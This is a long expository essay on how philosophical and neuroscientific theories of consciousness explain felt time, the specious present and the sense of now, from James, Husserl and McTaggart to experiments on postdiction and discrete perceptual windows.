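# How Theories of Consciousness Explain the Felt Flow of Time, the Specious Present and the Sense of Now

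## What a theory of felt time has to explain

The experience of time, or temporal consciousness, is the awareness of change, succession and duration, and the sense of being at a present moment. Philosophers have argued about it since Augustine, psychologists were measuring it in laboratories by the nineteenth century, and neuroscientists now look for the brain processes behind it. Much of this work concerns the second or so in which someone hears a phrase or sees a hand wave. Experience at that scale has features that clocks don't measure and fundamental physics has no term for, so theories of consciousness have to account for them some other way.

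### Four features in four notes

Beethoven's Fifth Symphony opens with three short Gs and a long E flat. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi, 2024) uses these notes to break down the experience of time. In this example, a listener has heard the three Gs, and the E flat has just begun.

She hears a motif, not just an E flat. The three Gs have stopped sounding in the concert hall but are still part of what she hears. The silence before the first note no longer is, and she would have to recall it from memory. Philosophers use the term "specious present" for the short stretch of time that she experiences as present. Estimates of its length range from a fraction of a second to several seconds.

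The felt flow of time is the impression that moments succeed one another and slip from the now into the past. Comolatti and colleagues use the term only for the slipping, not for how fast time seems to go. They think the flow continues through silence, as in John Cage's piece *4′33″*. William James had argued in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that nobody's silence is really empty, because a person with eyes shut and nothing to listen to still has heartbeats, breathing and scraps of sentences, which supply the change.

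The listener seems to be at the E flat end of this stretch. New notes appear there, and if she taps her foot, she does so from there. It is not obvious why she feels located at that end. People typically feel that they are in the middle of the space they perceive, and we can at least describe a mind that felt itself to be in the middle of its present, or back among the Gs. The impression of being at one privileged time, from which one perceives and acts, is called the centred now. The E flat is also more vivid than the Gs, and this greater prominence is called the salience of the now.

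These features normally occur together, but explaining one does not necessarily explain the others. An extended present, for example, need not flow. Barry Dainton, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010), distinguishes strong dynamists, who think experience has an intrinsic directed flow, from moderate dynamists, who think people perceive change and succession directly but find no additional flow in them. Moderate dynamism may be wrong about human beings, but it looks coherent, and it allows a specious present without felt flow. Visual space, too, is extended all at once without seeming to flow. A theory that explains how one experience can contain several notes therefore still has to explain why they seem to slip away.

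The theory that Comolatti and colleagues defend shows a similar gap between the felt flow and the centred now. They work within integrated information theory, which holds that the structure of causes and effects among a system's parts fully accounts for its experience. They derive the flow from a directed grid, a row of units in which each unit connects more strongly to its neighbour on one side than on the other. Nothing in that row puts the listener at one end, so to explain the centred now they separately suggest that one end has denser connections to brain areas that drive action. If that is right, a brain without those denser connections could presumably have the flow but lack the centring.

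Comolatti and colleagues use the same wiring to explain why the now is salient, but explaining why a moment stands out does not yet explain why one seems to be located at it. A cymbal crash can dominate a listener's experience through the next half-second of near silence without her feeling that she is still at the crash. Comolatti and colleagues allow for something like this when they say that a sudden sound, or a sudden pause in a drone, can make its own moment stand out without disturbing the flow around it.

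### Kelly, James and the specious present

The word "specious" comes from an amateur, E. Robert Kelly, a Boston cigar manufacturer who had apparently retired early and who published *The Alternative: A Study in Psychology* anonymously in 1882. James quoted a long passage from it and credited "E. R. Clay", and commentators repeated the name although no record of such an author existed. Andersen, in *The Development of the ‘Specious Present’ and James’ Views on Temporal Experience*, thinks James most likely got the book through Kelly's son, who was a friend. Her earlier study with Rick Grush, *A Brief History of Time Consciousness* (2009), traced the idea through a line of philosophers beginning with Thomas Reid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness*, Emily Thomas has since found eighteenth-century English forerunners and an early attempt by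 Herschel to measure the shortest duration people can experience.

Kelly called the experienced present "specious" because he thought the real present was only the boundary between past and future. On his view, what people take for the present, such as a whole bar of a song or the whole track of a meteor, is a piece of the recent past "delusively given" as the present. James kept the name but thought the durationless present was an abstraction that people reach by reflection and never experience. He described the present they do experience as "no knife-edge, but a saddle-back", with some breadth and a view toward both past and future. He wrote that events enter the specious present at one end and leave at the other, while it stands still like a rainbow on a waterfall.

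People see a waving arm move, but they have to work out that a clock's hour hand has moved by comparing its position with one they remember. Andersen gives this contrast as a standard reason for believing in the specious present. It is hard to reconcile with Reid's view that the breadth of the felt present is just memory and that, strictly speaking, a person perceives one slice of a movement and remembers the rest. Anyone who agrees with Reid has to explain what kind of memory could make the arm look so unlike the hour hand.

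James wrote, "A succession of feelings, in and of itself, is not a feeling of succession." He was attacking the seemingly obvious theory that successive events in the world cause successive brain events, which produce successive mental states, and that the mind therefore knows about the succession. But mental states can follow one another without the mind knowing that they do. If a listener hears a G and then, as a wholly separate experience, an E flat, she has had two experiences in a row, and neither contains the fact that one came after the other.

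Dainton uses an example to distinguish a succession of experiences from an experience of succession. Five people stand in line facing a tennis match with their eyes shut, and each in turn opens them for a moment. Together they have five successive views of the rally, but none of them experiences it as a succession. One person who had all five glimpses would not obviously do so either, unless something connected the glimpses. Philosophers disagree about what that connection is. Some think consciousness is a series of static snapshots, and they deny that people perceive succession directly and try to explain why people seem to.

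We therefore need to distinguish clock time from experienced time. Clock time is what clocks measure, and brain events occur in it like all other events. Experienced time is the order, duration and direction that events have within experience. The two agree well enough for someone to catch a ball, but they can differ in detail. James noted that when signals and clicks come in very quick succession, people can be sure that the series took some time and still get its order backwards.

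### Why physics makes felt time puzzling

If time itself flows, the feeling that it flows may need little explanation, because the mind could simply be noticing it. Philosophers have disputed whether time flows since McTaggart's *The Unreality of Time* (1908), which distinguishes two ways people order events. The B series orders them from earlier to later, and this order is permanent, because if one event is ever earlier than another, it always is. The A series orders them from the far past through the present to the far future, and an event's place in it keeps changing. In McTaggart's example, the death of Queen Anne is always the death of an English queen, with the same causes and effects, but it was once future, then present, and is now getting further into the past.

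McTaggart thought that time requires the A series because only the A series involves real change. He also thought that the A series is contradictory, because every event would have to be past, present and future. The natural reply is that each event has these properties one after another. McTaggart answered that this means the event has been future, is present and will be past, so the reply assumes the A series it is meant to defend. He concluded that time is unreal.

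Most of the later argument keeps his distinction but sets that conclusion aside. Prosser (2013), in *The Passage of Time*, describes the two theories that grew from the distinction. According to the A-theory, exactly one time is objectively present, and which time that is keeps changing; this change is robust passage. According to the B-theory, times differ only in being earlier than, later than or simultaneous with one another, and "now" picks out a time much as "here" picks out a place. Prosser warns against confusing passage with direction. If some physical process ran only when an object pointed north, space would have a direction, but no one would suppose that space passes. Price (2009), in *The Flow of Time*, likewise distinguishes a privileged present, an objective direction and something flux-like in time itself, and doubts that anyone has made good sense of any of them.

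Physics offers the A-theory little support. In *Bridging the neuroscience and physics of time* (2021), the neuroscientist Buonomano and the physicist Rovelli give two established reasons. First, the elementary laws are symmetrical under time reversal, so if Newton's equations permit a process, they also permit it in reverse. The difference we see between past and future comes from statistics and from the low entropy (roughly, the high degree of order) of the early universe. Second, relativity leaves no objective fact about what is happening "now" on a distant spaceship. These results make it natural to picture spacetime as a block universe, a single whole in which all times are equally real and none is privileged. Entropy gives the block universe a direction, but by Prosser's distinction a direction does not amount to passage.

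The physicist David Mermin (2013) points out in *QBism as CBism* that physics, before relativity as well as after, deals only with relations between one time and another. A spacetime diagram shows a person's life as a line, and no point on the line has any special status. Yet that person would expect to find "something like a glowing point" moving along it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap reported that this worried Einstein, who thought that the experience of the now means something special for human beings which physics cannot capture. Mermin thinks the worry comes from mistaking a useful diagram for reality.

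Both A-theorists and B-theorists need a theory of felt time, though B-theorists need one more urgently. McTaggart gave a reason why A-theorists need one. Specious presents vary in length, so a note may have dropped out of one listener's present while it is still in another's. If the objective present were the specious present, the note would be past and present at once. If the objective present has some other length, or none, then it is not the present that anyone experiences, and the experienced present still has to be explained. *Becoming, Duration, and the Evolving Block Universe* (2026) defends real becoming using George Ellis's model, in which spacetime grows as time goes on, but grants that even the full model does not specify how this growth relates to the time people experience as passing. Whether people experience robust passage at all, or merely believe that they do, is a separate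 dispute.

### What counts as an explanation

Researchers in this field use "explain" for at least three different achievements. One is to find a neural correlate, a brain process that accompanies a given feature of felt time. James offered an early candidate. He proposed that each stimulus leaves brain activity that fades gradually, so that newer and older processes overlap at any moment, and that the amount of overlap determines how much duration a person feels. He did "not pretend to say" why such a combination of processes should produce such an experience. For modern versions, Kent and Wittmann (2021) caution in *Time consciousness* that brains integrate information over many different spans, and that a given span may serve perception or action and have nothing to do with the experienced present. Finding a process of about the right length is therefore weak evidence by itself.

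A functional explanation shows what the feature is good for. Buonomano and Rovelli describe the brain as gathering traces of the past to compute possible futures and steer behaviour, and they treat the subjective flow of time as part of that process. This helps explain why an animal would retain the last second and anticipate the next, but it is less clear that the animal has to feel time passing while it does so. James imagined a creature that was conscious of only a single moment, but whose mechanism still brought up its ideas in a sensible order. Such a creature could make an apt speech while aware only of the word it was saying. He doubted that a highly developed practical life could work that way, but he thought it conceivable. If it is, the usefulness of tracking time does not settle how time feels.

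Comolatti and colleagues attempt the more ambitious task of matching the structure of felt time to a physical structure. They first describe the experience, in which moments point away from the now, overlap, nest inside one another and join up in an ordered way. Then they look for a physical structure whose parts have corresponding relations. If the match holds, it explains more than a correlation would, because it gives a reason why this structure should accompany flow and another should accompany, say, spatial extent. But it depends heavily on the initial description, and a loose match is easy to find. McTaggart noticed that the letters of the alphabet have an order, but that this order doesn't determine which way to run through them. Similarly, a structure that had only order would match a row of notes without capturing how they slip by in one direction. A sceptic can also accept the match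 and still ask why such a structure should feel like anything.

These achievements are easily mistaken for one another, so it helps to ask of every theory which of the four features it explains. A theory may explain the specious present well without addressing the centred now, which is fine as long as nobody presents it as a theory of felt time in general.

A theory must explain felt flow without presupposing that time flows. The mathematician Hermann Weyl, whom Buonomano and Rovelli quote to represent the static view, wrote that the objective world simply is, and that it seems to happen only to a consciousness "crawling upward along the world line of my body". But crawling is a change of place over time, and the world line already includes all the times there are. Weyl has therefore removed passage from the world but reintroduced it in the mind. A theory can appeal to brain events that come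 earlier and later in clock time, since the B-theory allows for those, but it cannot appeal to a now that moves.

A theory of felt time should also be open to counterevidence. James's proposal does fairly well, at least in principle, because it would be wrong if felt duration changed while the overlap of fading processes stayed the same. Comolatti and colleagues conjecture that directed grids underlie the flow, and admit that little is known about whether the brain has them or where. If a thorough search of the brain areas that serve speech and music found no such grids, that would count strongly against their conjecture. Functional accounts are harder to refute, because a theorist can find a use for almost any feature after the fact. To make such an account testable, the theorist has to name a condition in which the feature would no longer be useful and predict that it will disappear in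 that condition.

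## How the brain groups and revises events in time

Estimates of how long the present lasts range from a few hundredths of a second to twelve seconds, mainly because participants in the experiments did different tasks. Hearing a gap between two clicks, for example, requires different abilities from following a film.

### Flicker, gaps and order

In a flicker experiment, a light flashes faster and faster until the viewer sees it as steady. According to *Time Slices* (Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski, 2016), this happens when the gaps between flashes shrink to about 16 milliseconds (ms), and a fluttering sound becomes steady at about the same rate. The senses differ more when there are only two stimuli. People can separate two clicks 1 to 3 ms apart, but they need about 10 ms for two taps on the skin and about 25 ms for two flashes.

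In other experiments, people judge whether two stimuli were simultaneous. The threshold is the delay at which they still answer "simultaneous" half the time. *Event timing in human vision* gives thresholds of 2 to 3 ms for clicks in different ears, 20 to 30 ms for touch and 50 to 60 ms for vision. For a flash paired with a beep, the threshold can exceed 100 ms. When people have to say which stimulus came first, the threshold is usually the delay at which they are right 75 per cent of the time. For sounds, this is about 20 ms for trained listeners and up to 60 ms for untrained ones. So at some delays, a listener can tell that two clicks were not simultaneous but can't say which came first.

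Some of the lowest thresholds probably have little to do with perceiving time. *The perceived present* (White, 2020) describes an experiment in which listeners correctly judged the order of two sounds about 0.2 ms apart by noticing that the pair resembled one variant of a consonant or another. White finds convincing evidence that people perceive order itself only when the gap is at least about 18 to 20 ms.

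People can also use the order of two events without being able to report it. Dennett and Kinsbourne, a philosopher and a neurologist, cite a 1973 study by Efron, whose subjects easily distinguished pairs of sounds, flashes or vibrations that differed only in which component came first. They could do this when the delay between the components was a fraction of what they needed to say which came first. Their brains must have registered the order, but only as a difference in how the whole pair seemed.

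An instant, the shortest moment that people can tell apart in experience, is also usually said to last tens of milliseconds. The psychologist Ernst Pöppel attributes this length to a brain rhythm. *In the jungle of time* (Zhou, Pöppel and Bao, 2014) proposes that the brain treats everything within one cycle of an oscillation, lasting some tens of milliseconds, as simultaneous. As evidence, the paper cites reaction times, which tend to cluster in peaks 30 to 40 ms apart.

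### Masking and motion

In backward masking, a second stimulus, called a mask, appears less than about 100 ms after a target and can stop people from seeing the target at all. In a version called metacontrast, the target is a disc and the mask is a ring that fits closely around it. People report only the ring, but they do better than chance when they have to guess whether there were two stimuli.

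Experimenters can measure how long the brain collects information about motion by lengthening a moving display until extra time no longer helps the viewer detect the movement. *Temporal Integration Windows for Naturalistic Visual Sequences* (Fairhall, Albi and Melcher, 2014) puts the typical window for both masking and motion at about 100 to 150 ms. But *The three-second "subjective present"* (White, 2017) cites about 100 ms for ordinary motion and as much as 3,000 ms for motion hidden in visual noise. The brain apparently collects information until it has enough to detect the movement, so there may be no fixed window for motion.

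### The three-second hypothesis

Pöppel also proposed a much longer unit, a window of up to about three seconds in which the brain automatically binds events together, whatever they are. In his view, these windows make up the "subjective present". Zhou and colleagues suggest that the window lets the brain compare successive states before the earlier one fades.

People accurately reproduce the length of a sound or a light up to 2 or 3 seconds, and less accurately after that. They can keep time with a regular beat when the beats are about 1.2 seconds apart, but they increasingly fail to anticipate the beats as the interval grows from 1.8 to 3.6 seconds. Listeners group a metronome's identical clicks into patterns, such as one strong click and two weak ones, as long as a group lasts no more than about 2.5 seconds. When people look at an ambiguous drawing such as the duck-rabbit, what they see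 switches roughly every 3 seconds.

White's 2017 review finds a much less clear pattern. In the reproduction studies that Pöppel cited, people increasingly underestimated durations as they grew longer, with no clear break at three seconds. White does report a break in one experiment from 1930, in which Woodrow found that people's reproductions varied by about 8 to 10 per cent for intervals up to 2 seconds and by 16 to 17 per cent for longer ones. His subjects said that reproducing the longer intervals felt like guesswork. If short intervals are timed automatically, a distracting second task should disturb the timing of only the longer ones. One study found signs of this, but three others found that distraction had similar effects on both sides of the supposed boundary.

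White concludes that no single duration is special. He complains that the hypothesis is hard to refute, because some defenders count any duration from 300 ms to 3 seconds as support. Kent and Wittmann accept that several separate mechanisms may lie behind the results, but think it significant that so many of the results fall in a similar range.

Most of these tasks use beeps, beats or simple pictures. To get closer to ordinary experience, Fairhall and colleagues scrambled silent 12.8-second clips from seven little-known films. They divided each clip into windows and shuffled the pieces inside each window, so no piece moved further than the window's length. Fifteen people watched clips with windows of 0.8, 1.6, 3.2, 6.4 or 12.8 seconds and rated, from 1 to 9, how hard each clip was to follow. The pieces were 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8 seconds long, so the experimenters could vary the amount of shuffling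 separately from the window length.

If the brain can easily reorder events within two or three seconds, the clips should suddenly become harder to follow once the shuffling extends beyond that. The largest increase in difficulty came between 1.6 and 3.2 seconds and was about one and a half times the next largest. It was also the only one that remained significant after the experimenters corrected for cuts and for how much the picture changed from frame to frame. They then tested 28 new people with shuffling windows from 1.2 to 4.4 seconds. The largest increase came between 2 and 2.8 seconds and was more than twice the next largest.

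The effect is fairly small, since average ratings in the first experiment spanned only about 1.5 points of the nine-point scale. The films' shots averaged 2.78 seconds, close to the proposed window, which may have affected the ratings, although shot lengths varied widely and the correction for cuts should have removed much of their influence. A bigger problem is that viewers rated how hard the clips were to follow, not how much they seemed to see at once. Someone could follow a scrambled clip while clearly noticing that its pieces were out of order. The experiment is decent evidence for a limit on how much the brain can reorder without effort, but that limit might belong to working memory rather than the specious present.

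### Why estimates of the specious present differ

Dainton, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Specious Present*, collects estimates that differ by a factor of forty:

| Estimate | Proposed by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.3 seconds | Galen Strawson | philosophical reflection on experience |
| 0.5 seconds or less | Barry Dainton | philosophical reflection on experience |
| 0.75 seconds | Vittorio Benussi | experiments with brief displays, on the longest change people grasp as a unit |
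| 1 to 1.5 seconds | Michael Lockwood | philosophical reflection on experience |
| 2 to 3 seconds | Ernst Pöppel | reproducing, grouping and synchronising tasks |
| up to 5 seconds | Paul Fraisse | a review of research on perceived duration |
| about 12 seconds | William James | experiments on recalling series of sounds |

James's figure is the easiest to explain because he took it from experiments that measured short-term memory. In these experiments, by Wundt and Dietze, people heard a rapid series of brief sounds and then recalled it. Wundt's subjects could do this accurately for series of up to 3.6 to 6 seconds, and Dietze's for up to 12. James may have been using "specious present" in a broad sense that included whatever people can easily recall from short-term memory. If so, he and Strawson were estimating different things.

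Dainton challenges Pöppel's figure of two to three seconds with a simple experiment. A person claps three times, about a second apart, and considers at the third clap whether they are still directly aware of the first. Dainton expects the answer to be no. This is a reasonable test of whether a sound is still present to the listener, but it may be unfair to Pöppel because little connects the separate claps. Kent and Wittmann give the example of the phrase "Hey Jude", which people hear as a whole even though "Hey" is over by the time "Jude" begins. Whether "Hey" is then part of the present or just a well-connected memory depends partly on how we choose to define "present".

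Clock time and experienced time also differ at short durations. A flash that lasts 1 ms can produce a visual experience lasting 100 to 400 ms, and a stimulus can take 60 to 500 ms to produce any experience. These discrepancies matter for an estimate of 300 ms, but they could hardly account for a difference between one second and twelve.

Kent and Wittmann's warning against equating integration with the experienced present applies even when the integration window is measured perfectly. The brain may need three seconds of noisy dots to detect their motion, but the resulting experience may be a brief impression that the dots are drifting left. Herzog and colleagues make a similar point about short windows. When two discs shown within about 40 ms of each other look simultaneous, this shows how finely the brain resolves time in that task, but not how long the resulting experience lasts.

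White proposed in 2020 that the brain holds finished perceptual information for up to about 100 ms and labels it "present", while separate labels record order and duration. If two flashes come 30 ms apart, both can be labelled "present" for a while, even though one is also labelled "earlier". White admits that there is very little direct evidence for this store. A 100 ms store would also be too short to hold even one whole short G from the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony at a normal tempo. His perceived present therefore looks more like the most recent part of the specious present than the whole of it.

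### Later events that change earlier ones

The brain collects events over time, and sometimes a later stimulus alters how a person experiences an earlier one. Shimojo's *Postdiction* (2014) calls this effect postdiction. Backward masking is a simple case. When two spots flash in quick succession at different places, people see a single spot moving between them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the spots had different colours, and his question led to a stranger case of postdiction.

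Kolers and von Grünau tried it in 1976. Their viewers saw one spot that set off in the first colour and changed abruptly about halfway, and they could use a pointer to mark where it had changed. The effect is now known as colour phi. With the timings given in *The Logic of Appearance*, flashes of about 150 ms and a gap of about 50 ms, the two orders look like this:

- Clock time: red spot on the left (0–150 ms) → blank screen (150–200 ms) → green spot on the right (200–350 ms)
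- Experienced order: red spot on the left → red spot moving right → the moving spot turns green → green spot on the right

Until 200 ms, nothing on the screen indicates the next spot's colour or position, and the brain needs more time to register the spot once it appears. Yet the viewer experiences the spot as moving towards the right place and turning green before it gets there. So the brain must determine the middle of the experienced sequence after the green spot has appeared.

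The cutaneous rabbit is a similar illusion on the skin. Geldard and Sherrick tapped people's arms, for example five times at the wrist, twice near the elbow and three times on the upper arm, with 50 to 200 ms between taps. People felt evenly spaced hops up the arm, as if a small animal were running along it. The hops seemed to leave the wrist at the second tap. When the experimenters left out the later taps, people correctly felt all five at the wrist. Where someone feels the second tap therefore depends on a tap near the elbow that comes four intervals (200 to 800 ms) later.

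The flash-lag effect is weaker evidence for postdiction. If a light flashes at the same place as a moving object, the flash seems to lag behind it. Herzog and colleagues describe one explanation, in which the flash makes the brain restart its calculation of the motion and date the result to the moment of the flash. *Asynchrony in Visual Consciousness and the Possible Involvement of Attention* reports a related proposal that the brain gathers events for about 80 ms after a sudden change and dates the result to the start of that period. But *Decoding time from space* (2026) describes a simpler alternative from Whitney and Murakami. A moving object primes the cells along its path, so the brain may process it faster than the flash, in which case no later event has revised an earlier one.

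Sequential metacontrast lets experimenters study a much longer period. A vertical line appears for 20 ms, followed about every 40 ms by a pair of lines, one on each side, with each pair further out than the last. Viewers see two streams spreading from the centre but do not see the central line. If the lower half of that line sits slightly to the left or right of its upper half, viewers see the same shift in the stream, although every later line is straight. If a later line has the opposite shift, the two cancel and viewers can only guess the direction.

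Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, varied the delay between the two opposite shifts. The shifts still cancelled when the later one came at 290 or 450 ms, but not at 570 ms, when viewers reported the later shift. Even after the experimenters explained the display to the same viewers and asked them to report only the central line's shift, nobody could do it with the opposite shift at 290 ms, and only about half could at 450 ms.

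The next experiment tested whether closeness in time determined which shifts merged. Lines with shifts appeared at 0, 330 and 490 ms. The shifts at 0 and 330 ms merged, but viewers could report the one at 490 ms separately, even though it came only 160 ms after the previous one. When the central line, shown at 0 ms, was straight, viewers could report both later shifts. The results suggest that a window opens when the display starts and closes at around 450 ms, and that the brain combines only what falls on the same side of that boundary.

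### Revised before experience or after it?

If the brain revises events, it could do so before or after the person experiences them. Dennett and Kinsbourne described both possibilities for colour phi. On the reading they call Stalinesque, after Stalin's show trials, the brain holds back the red spot until the green one arrives, makes up the motion in between and then presents the edited sequence to consciousness. On the Orwellian reading, named after the rewriting of history in *1984*, the viewer is briefly conscious of a still red spot and then a still green one, but the brain immediately replaces that memory with a false memory of motion.

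Reaction times don't settle whether the brain revises an event before or after it becomes conscious. Suppose viewers have to press a button as soon as they experience a red spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect them to press it equally fast whether or not a green spot follows 200 ms later, which would seem to show that they were conscious of red before green appeared. But a Stalinesque theorist, who holds that the revision comes before consciousness, can answer that the brain started the button press unconsciously. Metacontrast is open to the same two readings, since the ring may either keep the disc out of consciousness or erase the memory of a disc that the viewer briefly saw. The viewer can't tell which happened, because a false experience and an instantly falsified memory would seem the same to her.

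Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that this is "a difference that makes no difference". The question has an answer only if contents become conscious at some finishing line in the brain, an idea they call the Cartesian Theater and reject. In their Multiple Drafts model, different parts of the brain fix different contents at different times and keep revising them, and no version is the official one.

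They also distinguish when the brain represents an event from when it represents the event as happening. In January 1815, British soldiers died at the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after their government had signed a peace treaty in Belgium. A commander in Calcutta might have heard about the battle before the treaty, but he could have learned the true order from the dates on the letters. Similarly, the brain can represent A as coming before B even if the information about B arrived first. So colour phi needs no backward causation. They also think the brain doesn't need to generate the missing frames of motion, because it only has to conclude that the spot moved.

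They use the same distinction against the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet. Libet estimated that a touch needs up to 500 ms of activity in the cortex before a person consciously feels it, yet people don't feel touches half a second late. In some trials he stimulated the left side of the cortex, which produces a tingle in the right hand, and then touched the left hand. People reported the sensation in the left hand first. Libet concluded that the brain refers a touch back in time to the cortex's first response to it, 10 to 20 ms after the touch. This would be astonishing if he meant that the experience itself travels backwards, but not if he meant that a late experience carries an earlier date, as a letter does when it arrives days after it was written.

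Libet's evidence is weak in any case. He tested very few people, with inadequate controls, and nobody had replicated his results by the time Dennett and Kinsbourne wrote. The philosopher Patricia Churchland asked nine people to say "go" as soon as they felt a similar stimulus on the skin. They took 358 ms on average, so she argued that they must have been conscious of the stimulus by about 200 ms. Libet gave the Stalinesque answer that the brain can begin a word before the person is conscious of what prompted it.

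Dennett and Kinsbourne's view conflicts with that of the philosopher Hugh Mellor, who had argued that to see one event precede another, a person must see the earlier one first, so that the order of the perceptions fixes the order perceived. They reply that this is only partly true. A motion detector needs its signals in the right sequence, but once it has registered "left to right", the rest of the brain can use the result at any time. Efron's experiment supports them, at least for very short intervals, but it is much less clear that someone could hear a whole melody this way.

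Herzog's group takes the Stalinesque side. *Time Slices* reviews an experiment in which people saw two opposite shifts, lasting 60 ms in all, and experienced a single combined shift. A magnetic pulse to the back of the head up to 400 ms later could still change which shift dominated. Herzog and colleagues infer that people become conscious of the result only after that. In *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 18 people during sequential metacontrast. About 200 ms after a shifted line appeared, activity towards the back of the head carried information about when it had appeared, even if an opposite shift cancelled it. A different pattern, starting roughly 460 to 570 ms after the display began, distinguished correct from incorrect reports.

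Menétrey and colleagues interpret the early activity as unconscious because the viewers could not report the separate shifts. An Orwellian would say that this activity was a brief experience that the viewers immediately forgot. The recordings cannot rule that out, and Menétrey and colleagues accept that the recordings cannot show exactly when conscious perception occurs. The later pattern might also reflect the viewer's decision about what to report. From these experiments, we know much more than Dennett and Kinsbourne did about how and when the brain revises events, but the results fit both readings.

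Dennett and Kinsbourne are right that reports and button presses can't decide between the Orwellian and Stalinesque readings. They also make the much stronger claim that no functional difference would justify drawing the line between unconscious and conscious processing at one stage rather than another. But a well-supported theory of which brain processes are conscious could give a reason to draw it at a particular stage, and colour phi would then fit one reading or the other. Some critics have also argued that Dennett and Kinsbourne describe metacontrast incompletely and that a fuller description favours the Stalinesque reading.

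Colour phi may tell us little about consciousness. Keuninckx and Cleeremans (2021), in *The color phi phenomenon*, found that a small simulated neural network with feedback connections produced the effect without being trained to. They suggest that it may be a by-product of how such networks process signals over time. If so, explaining the effect lends no special support to a theory of consciousness, although the theory must still allow for experiences whose order differs from the order of the stimuli.

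### Does perception come in separate moments?

The idea that perception is a series of separate moments goes back at least to the Abhidharma school of Buddhism in the third century BC. In the simplest modern version, the brain takes a picture every so often, like a film camera. This would explain why stimuli in rapid succession can look simultaneous, and why turning wheels sometimes seem to spin backwards even in ordinary light. But both effects have other explanations. The brain's response to the earlier stimulus may simply persist until the later one arrives, and the wheel may seem to reverse because two interpretations of its motion compete. The camera model also doesn't easily explain how people can see apparent motion between stimuli only 3 ms apart, since a brain that took a picture every 40 ms would usually miss the difference.

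Herzog and colleagues propose a two-stage model in which the brain first analyses the scene unconsciously, almost continuously and in fine temporal detail, for up to about 400 ms. When the analysis settles on a stable interpretation, all the features become conscious together. They compare this to a digital watch, which counts the rapid vibrations of a crystal but changes its display only once a minute. Unlike the watch, the brain would have no fixed schedule, because harder scenes take longer to analyse.

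Those who think perception is continuous can accept the delay and say that experience runs smoothly a little behind the world, with each moment blending in some of what came just before and after. Herzog and colleagues answer that two opposite shifts should then look like one shift, then a mixture, then the other. People instead see a single shift that doesn't change. The boundary in sequential metacontrast is an even bigger problem for smooth blending, because shifts 330 ms apart combined while shifts 160 ms apart did not.

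This is good evidence that the brain sometimes integrates information in discrete windows, but much weaker evidence that experience as a whole comes in pieces. In the laboratory, a window opens when the display appears. Everyday scenes rarely have such a clear start, and Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues say that how windows begin in natural conditions still needs to be investigated. Shifts in one stream of lines also do not affect the other stream. If each moving object can have its own window, the windows may overlap, and experience need never update all at once.

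Herzog and colleagues also concede that experiments can't determine what a person experiences between one percept and the next. The old percept might stay until its replacement arrives, or the person might experience nothing. They say that people notice no jumps because no system can detect gaps finer than its own resolution. They think the brain records duration as it records colour, as a value attached to the percept. A line shown for 50 ms is labelled "50 ms", but the viewer does not experience it for 50 ms. The label could give the brain the line's duration, but it is harder to see how it could make the line seem to last.

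## Three models of how experience spans time

A label marked "50 ms" would allow a momentary experience to represent a line that lasts. Philosophers disagree about whether a momentary experience can represent duration, and most of their answers fit one of three models. On the snapshot model, experience is a series of momentary states, none of which presents change. On the retentional model, a momentary experience can have content that covers a stretch of time. On the extensional model, an experience of change is itself spread over a stretch of clock time. "Momentary" is used loosely here, because brain processes take time and many philosophers allow that even the briefest experience lasts a little.

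### Hearing C, D and E

Suppose that someone hears the notes C, D and E in quick succession, and that her specious present has room for two neighbouring notes but not for all three. The models then give these accounts:

| | Snapshot | Retentional | Extensional |
|---|---|---|---|
| While C sounds | brief experiences of C | brief experiences of C | the first part of an experience of C-then-D |
| While D sounds | brief experiences of D alone | brief experiences of "C just before, D now" | the rest of that experience, which is also the first part of an experience of D-then-E |
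| While E sounds | brief experiences of E alone | brief experiences of "D just before, E now" | the rest of the experience of D-then-E |
| What joins the experiences | close succession, similarity and memory | related contents, with the same note now further in the past | a shared part |

The three models differ about the moment when D has just begun. A snapshot theorist thinks the listener no longer experiences C, although she may have a memory or some other trace of it. A retentionalist thinks she experiences both notes at that moment, but experiences C as earlier. An extensionalist thinks her hearing of C is over but belongs to the same experience as her hearing of D, much as the start and end of a handshake belong to one handshake.

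### Husserl's nested retentions

Edmund Husserl developed the best-known retentional account in lectures between 1904 and 1906. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that consciousness has three components at every instant. The primal impression is the live experience of what is happening now, such as the note D in a melody. Retention is the present awareness of the preceding C as just past. Protention is the present awareness of what is about to come, which can be quite specific if the listener knows the tune but is often only an openness to something further.

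Retention is not ordinary memory. The listener has to bring back a tune she heard yesterday, but a retained note has not yet left her consciousness. Retentions also nest inside one another. If the notes come fast enough for her to retain all of them, her consciousness has this structure:

- When C sounds: C
- When D sounds: D, and just past (C)
- When E sounds: E, and just past (D, and just past (C))

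At E, she retains the whole of the previous moment, including its retention of C. Without this nesting, C would be just past in one experience and further past in the next, which by James's argument does not amount to an experience of C slipping away. With nesting, her experience at E includes both where C is now and where it was a moment ago, so she can experience it slipping away. It is less clear that nesting is enough for felt flow, because nested contents could also be static. And although the primal impression gives the model a "now", calling it that does not explain why she feels located there. Husserl kept revising the account and never published a definitive version.

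### Dainton's overlapping experiences

The philosopher John Foster noticed a problem for the view that people hear several notes together. If a listener hears C-then-D and afterwards D-then-E, D belongs to both experiences, yet she hears it only once.

Bertrand Russell suggested an answer in 1915, which Foster and later Dainton developed. The two experiences overlap in clock time, and her hearing of D is part of both. She hears it only once, as two overlapping stretches of road can share one bridge. Chains of overlapping experiences can make up a stream that lasts for hours. C and D are experienced together, and so are D and E, but C and E are not. If sharing D were enough to make C and E experienced together, everything since she woke up would belong to one specious present.

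Dainton calls this experienced togetherness "co-consciousness". He thinks it joins successive notes in the same basic way it joins the sight of a pianist to the sound of the piano, and that nothing simpler explains it. Prosser (2017), in *Rethinking the Specious Present*, does not see what makes the successive parts belong to one experience. Oliver Rashbrook objects that co-consciousness at a single time is transitive (if A is co-conscious with B, and B with C, then A is co-conscious with C), but co-consciousness across time is not, which suggests they are two relations. Dainton can answer that we know the relation from what it is like to experience it, not only from its logical properties.

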